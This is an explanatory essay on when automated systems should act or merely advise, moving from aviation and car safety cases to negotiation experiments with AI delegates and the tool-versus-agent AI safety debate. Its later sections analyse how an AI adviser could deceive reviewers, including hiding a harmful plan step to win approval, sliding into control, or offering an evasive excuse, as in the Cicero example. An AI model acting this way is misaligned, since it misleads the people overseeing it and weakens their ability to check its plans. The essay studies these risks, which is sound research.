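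The collision-avoidance system TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to two converging aircraft, but that coordination fails if one crew follows someone else. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller noticed late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS, the passenger crew obeyed the controller, and both aircraft descended into a collision that killed all 71 people on board. The controller was working alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the equipment that should have warned him. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the TCAS instruction when a controller contradicts it.

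Pilots still often deviate from the advice. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed radar records of 1,176 advisories in busy European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and judged compliance in two ways.

| Test of compliance | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies at the required vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
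| Same test, allowing for reaction time and acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The strict test is too harsh after eight seconds, because a pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the standard rate of descent. Under the more lenient test, roughly another 30% of pilots were moving in the right direction, but too weakly. Compliance was worst for instructions to climb or descend, never exceeding 33% on either test. The exact rates are uncertain because radar data are imprecise, but pilots' own accounts suggest a much smaller problem. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of advisories were not followed, most often because the pilot could see the other aircraft.

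Some of these departures may be sensible. About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued because an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude quickly with another at the next level. Like the doctor who knows about a patient's falls, the pilot has information that TCAS lacks, in this case that he or she already intends to level off. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that vertical separation was greater when pilots followed the advice correctly, and a pilot with a few seconds to decide may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

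On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre when an advisory appears, unless the pilot takes over. The system then no longer just advises but acts under the supervision of a pilot who can veto it. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of advisories, based on more than 130,000 flights by two Airbus models. This is the manufacturer's own analysis, and it measures how often crews accepted the autopilot rather than how much separation the aircraft achieved. Still, it suggests that many pilots who respond weakly by hand are not rejecting the advice.

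### Planning for a pilot who responds late or not at all

TCAS relies on many hand-written rules, and Katz and colleagues note that changing one can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very large for a collision and smaller for disturbing the pilot. A computer then works out the best advice for each situation.

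*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the underlying model, a Markov decision process. The *state*, *s*, records the aircraft's relative position and speeds. The *action*, *a*, is an advisory or none. Each pair has a value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The first term is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. The second is the average value of the states *s*′ that could follow, weighted by their probabilities *P*, with the best advisory *a*′ chosen in each. Dynamic programming solves the equation by applying it repeatedly until the values converge. Engineers compute the values before the flight and load them onto the aircraft as a table. In flight, the sensors give only a rough position, so ACAS X uses a weighted set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

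The pilot's behavior is part of *P*, because the aircraft's next state depends on whether the pilot has begun to respond. Early versions of the method assumed that pilots always respond in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from that assumption, and they extend the method to uncertain responses.

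An invented example shows why this changes the advice. Two aircraft have a 1% chance of colliding in 20 seconds, and a pilot must start climbing at least 10 seconds beforehand to avoid it. The system can alert the pilot now, or wait five seconds and learn for certain whether the climb is needed. It loses 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. One pilot always responds after five seconds. The other has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second, so the average delay is also five seconds.

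| | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot always takes 5 seconds | 10 | 0.1 |
| Pilot's delay varies | 26 | 40 |

With the predictable pilot, waiting is better because it avoids 99% of the alerts and still leaves time to climb. The variable pilot fails to start climbing in time in 16% of cases after an early alert and in 40% after a late one, so the system should alert now. The same approach can cover a pilot who might never respond, by giving some probability to a state in which no alert, however early, leads to a climb.

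When alerts come earlier, more of them turn out to be unnecessary, and Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts erode pilots' trust. If pilots then respond more slowly, the model of their behaviour becomes too optimistic. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, also found that models that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are least likely to respond.

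### Avoiding the ground

An automatic system can avoid much of this trade-off because it does not have to wait for a pilot. A conventional ground-proximity warning must come early enough for the pilot to pull up, so a fighter pilot flying low on purpose would hear many warnings about dangers they had already seen. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and, as the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explains, starts a recovery at the last instant. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

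Between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a working F-16 flew into the ground, killing 24 people. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits its automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count has a comparison group, and someone has to judge that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In some cases there is little doubt. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because of the system. A warning could not have worked because the trainee was unconscious.

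### Watching a car drive and leaving it alone

Emergency systems act for a few seconds, while other vehicle systems drive continuously. *Partial automation* steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel.

There is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer than the emergency features already in the same car do. PARTS found that cars with lane centring, the continuous steering that partial automation relies on, had 4.4% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system. Cars with only a warning and occasional steering corrections had 5.3% fewer. *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving*, in The Truth About Cars, describes a study of Nissan Rogues in which front-to-rear crashes were 49% less common with collision warning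 and automatic braking, and 54% less common when the car also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. IIHS concluded that partial automation itself had not shown a clear safety benefit. One likely reason is the decline in attention described in the previous section. In 2024 the American regulator linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, a partial system.

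Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had travelled 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to the company, they had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These results do not show that removing the driver from a partially automated car would make it safer. Waymo's cars carry far more sensors than an ordinary car and work in areas the company has mapped in advance, mostly on city streets in the 2025 data. Owners use partial automation on many kinds of road, particularly motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile but speeds are higher. The studies of partial automation also record only what equipment a car had, not whether the system was driving at the time. A fair test would run the same software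 on the same streets, with and without an ordinary driver watching.

It also matters who publishes the data. Waymo compared its own crash records with police reports on human drivers, but people often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo's researchers had to choose how to adjust for the unreported ones. Tesla publishes miles per crash for Autopilot, but comparing its newer cars on motorways with all American driving makes the system look safer than it is. Serious crashes are easier to compare because police record most of them, but they are rare. A later section discusses how many miles are needed to establish a difference.

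### When direct action is the safer choice

Automatic action has the clearest advantage over a warning when a person cannot respond in time. The person needs time to notice the danger, decide and act, and the car or aircraft then needs time to respond. If harm will come before all of this can happen, a warning will almost never prevent it. When there is more time, a person may contribute information that justifies the delay.

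The automatic action should also be narrow enough to test thoroughly. Braking a car in its lane and pulling an aircraft away from the ground are simple movements, and engineers can simulate most of the situations that call for them. Choosing where to steer in heavy traffic is much harder to test. A mistaken action must leave things in a safe state, and false alarms must be rare enough that they cause less harm than the system prevents.

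An automatic action that is usually safe, such as pulling over after a collision, can be dangerous in some situations. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over as designed, dragging her about 20 feet under the car.

A hospital's drug pump could reasonably stop by itself when the flow exceeds a fixed limit, if the patient can manage for a few minutes without the drug. But a doctor usually has time to check a new dose before the pump delivers it.

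Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of a system that acts automatically when it isn't needed. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down without asking the pilots. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

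MCAS's nose-down command was less limited than it looks, because Boeing had increased how far each activation could move the tail, and activations could repeat. The aircraft had two of the relevant sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single fault could trigger it falsely, which was dangerous near the ground.

Boeing also counted on pilots to recognise the failure and respond within seconds, although its manuals had not told them that MCAS existed. The automatic system therefore depended on the rapid human response that automatic action is supposed to make unnecessary. A warning system fails if the pilot misses a danger, but MCAS could itself create the danger that the pilot had to notice and correct.

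Boeing kept MCAS automatic when it revised the system, rather than turning it into a warning. The new version compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column. American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again with this version in November 2020.

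## Choosing between advisers and delegates in negotiation

At Überlingen, the cargo crew followed its equipment's advice and died because the other crew did something else. Parties in a negotiation depend on each other in a similar way. When several parties each have an AI, how one party uses its own affects what the others can get.

Zhu and colleagues describe three ways that players' choices affect one another when they trade. A player gains only from a trade that someone else accepts. Each completed trade changes what the two players hold, and therefore which trades remain possible for everyone. Every offer or refusal also reveals something about what a player values, which the others can use later.

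Human review also works differently in negotiation than in drug dosing. Vetoing an agreement affects the other side too, and there may be no correct answer to compare the veto with, whereas a doctor who overrides a dose affects one patient, and specialists can usually say afterwards which dose was right.

### What a veto costs each side

Suppose a hospital and a medical supplier each let an AI negotiate contracts, and the two systems reach 21 tentative agreements in a year. Twenty of them would each be worth £10,000 to the hospital and £10,000 to the supplier. The other would commit the hospital to buying, for five years, a drug that its doctors are about to stop using. That contract would cost the hospital £100,000 and earn the supplier £10,000.

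The hospital's AI doesn't know the doctors' plans, but the purchasing manager does. If every contract needs her approval, she rejects the harmful one, but also four good ones that she wrongly thinks are too expensive.

| | No review | Hospital's manager reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Good contracts signed | 20 | 16 |
| Harmful contracts signed | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital's gain | £100,000 | £160,000 |
| Supplier's gain | £210,000 | £160,000 |
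| Combined gain | £310,000 | £320,000 |

The manager's veto is worth £60,000 to the hospital and costs the supplier £50,000. If the harmful contract would lose the hospital only £60,000, review would still leave the hospital £20,000 better off, but the two organisations together would be £30,000 worse off. If the manager catches such a contract only 40% of the time, the hospital gains nothing on average from her review, even when the contract would lose it the original £100,000.

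More good contracts are lost when both sides review. If the supplier's manager also independently rejects a fifth of them, only about 13 of the 20 survive. The supplier's review doesn't protect the hospital from the five-year contract, because the supplier profits from that contract. These figures assume that every rejection is final. Fewer good contracts are lost if the two systems can return with a revised offer.

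### One model in three roles

Zhu and colleagues measured how much groups gained when their members could use the same AI as an adviser, a coach or a *delegate*. A delegate acts on a person's behalf within a task they assign. The 243 participants played a chip-trading game in 81 groups of three. Each player began with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had their own private values for the other colours, so two players could both profit from a swap.

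Each game lasted nine turns. In each turn, one player offered some chips of one colour in return for chips of another, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. Players received a $10 fee plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, based on how much the value of their chips had risen.

Every group played three games in random order, one with each kind of AI. The adviser recommended an offer or a reply, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not change or veto the move. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it. The delegate therefore acted autonomously, but only for one move at a time and only when a player chose to use it.

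All three roles used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions written for the game. The researchers scored each group by its total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Groups of people without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier experiment, and simulated groups of only AI players scored 0.595.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group score compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
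| *p*-value | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| *p*-value corrected for three comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Share of offers made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players preferred no AI. People who chose the adviser often valued keeping control, while those who chose the delegate liked having less to think about. The instructions gave players no information about how good the AI was.

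The first row gives the effect of having access to the AI, whether or not players used it. Only access to the delegate raised the group's score by the usual standard of significance (a *p*-value below 0.05), and that result is no longer significant after the researchers' own correction for making three comparisons. They also report a gain of 0.028 for individual players, and of 0.043 after adjusting for those who never delegated an offer. Neither figure is independent support, because the first is the group result divided by three and the second is the first divided by the 64.6% of players who delegated at least one offer.

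The comparison with no AI is also weaker than a randomised one, because it relies on the 216 people in the earlier experiment. The order of the three roles was random, but in a supplementary analysis that compared them directly and adjusted for how often players used the AI, players with the adviser were only 0.030 below those with the delegate (*p* = 0.28). The experiment makes it plausible that the delegate did better than the adviser, but does not establish it.

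### Did people filter out the AI's best offers?

Zhu and colleagues explain the delegate's advantage by a "human filter", meaning that players often changed or ignored the advice of the adviser and the coach, while the delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered. The AI proposed larger trades than people did, typically 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10, and the resulting trades created more value. Players with the adviser changed 29% of its recommended offers, more often making them smaller than larger. With the coach, only 30.5% revised their offer after reading its comments. When replying to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

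The accepted trades fit this account less well than one might expect.

| Accepted trades | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Offered with the AI | 158, average joint gain $3.20 | 160, average joint gain $3.29 |
| Offered without the AI | 157, average joint gain $2.68 | 186, average joint gain $3.11 |

Trades from offers made with the AI were about as common and as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games. Trades in the delegate games created about $179 more in total, and $158 of that came from offers people made by themselves, so changes to the AI's offers can't account for most of the difference. Players used the adviser for a larger share of their offers than they did the delegate, so they didn't bypass the adviser more often.

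Zhu and colleagues favour the explanation that the delegates' good offers led everyone to propose better trades. But adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted offers, and the offers people made on their own didn't improve there. Better bargainers may instead have chosen to play without the AI when they couldn't overrule it. Time pressure may also have mattered. The AI took over ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, and players with the adviser or coach then had to read its answer and decide, while the delegate acted on its own.

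Groups with access to the delegate scored about 0.62, slightly above the all-AI groups, although people still made half of the offers. The difference could be due to chance. But if human judgment only reduced the gains, these groups should have scored lower than the all-AI groups. Some players may have been good at choosing when to delegate.

### Players on the other side of the table

The experiment found no sign that, on average, delegates helped their users at other players' expense. Players in delegate games who made every offer themselves scored 0.218, about 22% more than players in the games without AI and slightly more than those who delegated offers (0.201). The gain for non-users was just short of significance before correction (*p* = 0.054) and well short of it afterwards (*p* = 0.16). Zhu and colleagues caution that these players had chosen not to use the AI and may have been better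 bargainers to begin with.

The rules also made exploitation difficult, because all players knew what each chip was worth to them and could refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. A buyer has less protection when facing a long contract with terms whose cost depends on future events.

The other players did not know when they were dealing with an AI, and knowing might have changed how they behaved. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in threes over how to split 12 points. Any two players could reach a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap arose because they received less in the deals they joined.

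Telling players that the AI was acting for a human hardly changed the gap, which was £0.148 a round compared with £0.160 for an AI described as independent. A person who uses a delegate could therefore earn less because of other people's attitudes to AI. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, access to the delegate raised the average player's score by about 16%, so an 18% penalty would cancel the gain. The two games differ too much for a precise comparison, but a delegate that helps its user in secret may not help once others know about it.

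The experiment did not test whether delegates are safe. The AI was already better than people at the game, and people working with an AI generally do worse than the better of the two alone, so some loss from human involvement was to be expected. No player's AI was faulty or deceptive, and a bad trade cost only a few dollars and had no consequences after the game. The experiment measured the kind of good deals the hospital would lose through review, but it included nothing like the five-year commitment that review might stop. The group score also adds everyone's gains together, so it can rise while one member does badly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's smaller, more even offers might build trust that benefits them in longer relationships, but nine turns were too few to show this.

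### Committing before the game begins

A delegate can help a group even if it is no cleverer than the people it represents. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, studied a game that resembles climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units of money and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds, though each would like the others to pay. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

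Some participants made their own payments. Others chose one of five simple programs to play for them, such as one that always paid 2 units or one that paid only if the others had paid enough in the previous round. A third set adjusted the settings of a program themselves. In both cases, they couldn't intervene once the game had started. The published version of the study, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), gives these results:

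| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Programs people chose | 13 of 15 |
| Programs people adjusted | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation worked as a commitment, because players who had to choose a strategy in advance couldn't stop paying halfway through out of temptation or anger at someone who had paid nothing. This advantage comes from removing the player's veto. But the samples are small. If delegation made no difference, a gap as large as that between 8 of 12 groups and 20 of 23 would still occur about one time in five. Payoffs also varied more with delegation, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

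The mixed groups of people and programs did no better than people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more, but the programs had contributed very slightly more.

A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a drawback to commitment. It tested 460 people in groups of four, which had a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed a target of 80 units. People who delegated contributed in more of the rounds. But when players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, significantly more than the groups that delegated.

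People playing for themselves could see how far they were from the target and adjust. The delegates followed rules their owners had written before the game, and often contributed too much or too little. When contributions were limited to 0, 2 or 4, groups that delegated put in about 92 units on average in the first game, 12 more than they needed. Their owners could then revise the rules, and in a second game the average fell to just under 80, slightly short of the target. In both games, contributions were also less equal within the groups that delegated. A person who can revise a delegate's instructions partway through might avoid some of these errors, but would also regain the chance to back out.

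### Advice that conflicts with the player's plan

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They write their moves in secret and reveal them together, so they have to negotiate alliances beforehand without knowing who will keep their word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero, an AI that both negotiates and moves, won 20 of 24 games against people.

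Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser. In 12 games with 41 human players, the software randomly assigned each player every turn to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and experienced players 6.4%. Both groups accepted far fewer of the suggested messages.

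Players did slightly better with advice on moves, especially when they also received advice on messages, and slightly worse with advice on messages alone. Novices who received both kinds did about as well as experienced players. Novices formally accepted only a third of the adviser's suggestions, but their final moves overlapped with those suggestions by about 70% on average, so acceptance rates understate its influence. Cicero, playing for itself in the other seats, still won eight of the 12 games. As in the chip game, people rejected much of the advice from an AI that played better than they did.

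Some of those refusals were sensible, because the advice could serve a different goal from the player's. Gu and colleagues found that when a player wanted an alliance, the adviser sometimes recommended moves that the prospective ally would see as hostile. A delegate would have made those moves. In one game, the adviser suggested that a player who had seized Warsaw from Russia answer Russia's complaint with an evasive excuse. The player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey for support instead, and held the city. Human review kept a misleading message from being sent, a benefit that points would not measure.

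### Threats, promises and the final signature

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between very capable AI systems, Clifton (2020) asks when people come to believe an artificial agent's commitments and how they behave when they do. The answer affects whether a veto helps, because the other side may offer less in return for a promise it knows a person can still cancel. Clifton cites an experiment in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when commitments were unenforceable.

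But a delegate that cannot back down can also make a threat more believable. Clifton distinguishes threats against a delegate's resources from threats against what its human overseer cares about most, and suggests that the second kind might be much worse. A person in the loop can refuse to carry out a ruinous threat, but an opponent can also frighten or persuade that person. Clifton therefore asks how to limit contact between people and delegates to reduce the risk from threats. The experiments described here did not measure how people or delegates respond to threats.

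People also refuse profitable deals, which can look like a mistake if we count only the gains from each deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Clifton notes that people tend to reject unfair splits, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Each refusal leaves both players with less, but a proposer who expects it has a reason to make a fairer offer. A delegate that accepts any profitable deal loses this protection against unfair offers.

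A party can keep a veto without renegotiating everything by setting limits beforehand and approving the exact deal at the end. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user tells an agent negotiating over $100 to give the other side $43 if it refuses $42. The agent provisionally agrees to $43 and asks the user to approve that deal, and the user does.

The instruction had settled the price, so the final approval only needed to catch a deal that departed from the instruction or that new information had made unwise. The hospital's manager could use her approval in the same way. She would agree a price range with the AI in advance and, before signing, check whether the doctors still intend to use the drug. The check would stop the five-year contract, and the agreed range would give her less reason to reject the four good ones over price.

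## Judging whether a highly capable AI is safer as an adviser

The purchasing manager can stop the five-year contract because she understands its terms and knows the doctors' plans. If an AI planned much better than people do, she might not be able to follow its reasoning, and it might already have taken everything she knows into account. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether people would still be safer if such an AI only gave advice.

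### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that advises in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he distinguishes a "tool" from an "agent" and gives Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

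A tool and an agent can share the same first step, in which a program calculates from a fixed set of data which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers can separate the step that finds the best action from the step that carries it out.
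2. A program that only finds and displays the best action has no goal that deceiving its user would serve.
3. A user who sees the action and its predicted effects can reject a bad one.
4. Therefore a highly capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent.

He also expected such a tool to be extremely useful, perhaps useful enough to work out how to build a safe agent.

Programmers have kept calculation and execution separate. Anthropic's programming agent can write a plan without carrying it out, and language models acquired much of their general ability by learning to predict text. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) challenged the usual assumption that a superintelligent system would be a single mind pursuing a goal. But if finding the right action is the hard part, anyone who has a tool that recommends actions can turn it into an agent by adding a few lines of code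 to execute them.

It is less clear that a tool has no reason to deceive. Engineers can write a rule for scoring routes, but they don't write the rule a language model uses to choose its words. Developers train the model to imitate human writing and then reward the answers that people approve of. LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI, warns in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this training can unintentionally produce anything from flattery to deception. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to advanced AI might make a tool mode impossible, such as copying a human mind without understanding how it works. Today's models may be closer to that case than to Google Maps.

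Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). The core of his reply is an argument about what a display involves:

1. A system that displays plans needs some criterion for choosing what to show and how to explain it.
2. Criteria that sound harmless in English can favour harmful answers once a powerful system optimises for them.
3. People cannot check many of the plans for which they would most want such a system.
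4. Therefore confining a system to advice leaves most of the work of making it safe still to do.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts with near certainty that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. This outcome meets the request, because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing. If a designer instead had the system choose whatever answer leads to a good outcome, it might tell the patient something false. Yudkowsky argued that the phrase "just make suggestions" is not yet a specification, but he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

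As an example of advice that is hard to check, Yudkowsky imagined a system recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer. Nobody could verify by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Evidence from earlier sections supports his worry, since reviewers missed many errors made by far less capable systems. Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to find. By his account, researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, but anyone can check one of its solutions by turning the cube. A laboratory could similarly make the protein and test it. His argument is strongest for plans whose effects people can discover only by carrying them out, such as reforming a whole health service.

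### The pressure to let the AI act

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason to expect that they won't:

1. Users want things done, and advice is only a means to that.
2. A person who must approve each action slows the system down and, once the AI is good enough, makes its results worse.
3. Markets and armed forces reward those who get better results sooner.
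4. Therefore agents will replace tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

The cost of waiting for a person follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, and a better AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If human review takes half of the total time, making the AI a hundred times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.98 times, and no further improvement in the AI can more than double the overall speed. An organisation therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI improves.

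Gwern's example of falling accuracy is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people contributed by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Chess is an unusually favourable case for the computer, because the rules are fixed and the computer has all the information about the position that a player has.

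Companies have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies build agents because their customers want them. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who wants a different approach, similarly acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. But users don't always prefer to delegate. In the chip-trading game, more players wanted the adviser again than the delegate.

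Karnofsky considered the objection that people would race to build agents. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent to gain an advantage would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security against such people. That reply addresses a reckless programmer better than it addresses a hospital that drops one approval after another to keep up with its workload.

Gwern's other argument concerns intelligence:

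1. An AI learns and reasons better when it can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which experiments to try.
2. An agent can do whatever a tool does by taking no action except answering.
3. Therefore the best agent will be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so.

Medical trials show the value of making choices while gathering data. A trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. But many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an image to process in detail, take place inside the computer, so an AI can make them and still only advise people. Critics also point out that current systems get much of their intelligence from learning to predict a large, fixed body of data, and that the part that acts can be a fairly small addition. How much intelligence a system loses by having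 no power to act in the outside world is still an open question.

### Harm through advice alone

In *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, Armstrong (2012) argues that the danger lies in the system's summary of its plan. A superintelligent system's most efficient plan will consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long sequence of commands, and is unlikely to include an explicit instruction to "kill all humans". The person deciding sees only the system's summary of where those steps lead, so that summary has to be honest and complete. People can't train the system to write good summaries just by picking the ones they like, because they don't know what a good summary of an incomprehensible plan would contain.

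Reviewers can also miss a dangerous step that is visible in the plan. Suppose the hospital's software recommends a 400-line script to tidy up the pharmacy database, and one line gives the software control of the drug pumps. A technician who runs the script without understanding that line turns the adviser into an agent. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that good plans will tend to give the AI control like this even if it does not have power as a goal, because the best plan uses the available resources well and the AI is one of the most useful.

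Some of Armstrong's readers objected that the machine he described was different from Karnofsky's tool. That tool reports which plans would score highest *if someone carried them out*, and doesn't choose its words for their effect on the reader. To see why this difference matters, suppose a hospital asks its software how to save money. Plan A is to renegotiate supply contracts, and Plan B is to cancel follow-up blood tests that some patients need.

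| What the software displays | Saving if managers follow it | Chance that they follow it | Expected saving from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described in full | £1 million | 90% | £0.9 million |
| Plan B, described in full | £3 million | 10% | £0.3 million |
| Plan B, without mentioning the tests | £3 million | 80% | £2.4 million |

Software that ranks plans by how much each would save if followed puts Plan B first. Hiding the cancelled tests would not increase that saving, so the software does not hide them, and managers who read about them will probably refuse the plan. Software that ranks *displays* by their expected saving hides the tests, because managers are more likely to approve the plan without seeing them. Rewarding a model for answers that people approve of brings it closer to the second kind of software, because the reward depends on how the reader reacts.

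Advice can also do harm even when every answer is honest and each user benefits. Gwern notes that so many drivers follow route-planning apps that the apps change the traffic they are meant to predict. If each driver takes the route that looks fastest, traffic as a whole can slow down.

### How persuasive an AI can be

An adviser that misleads people does more damage if it is also good at persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

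In the first three experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the control chat did. The AI figure is calculated from its reported lead over the human groups.

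| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | – | about 13 |

The people had help and incentives to do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The gap narrowed after coaching, but the debaters' improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

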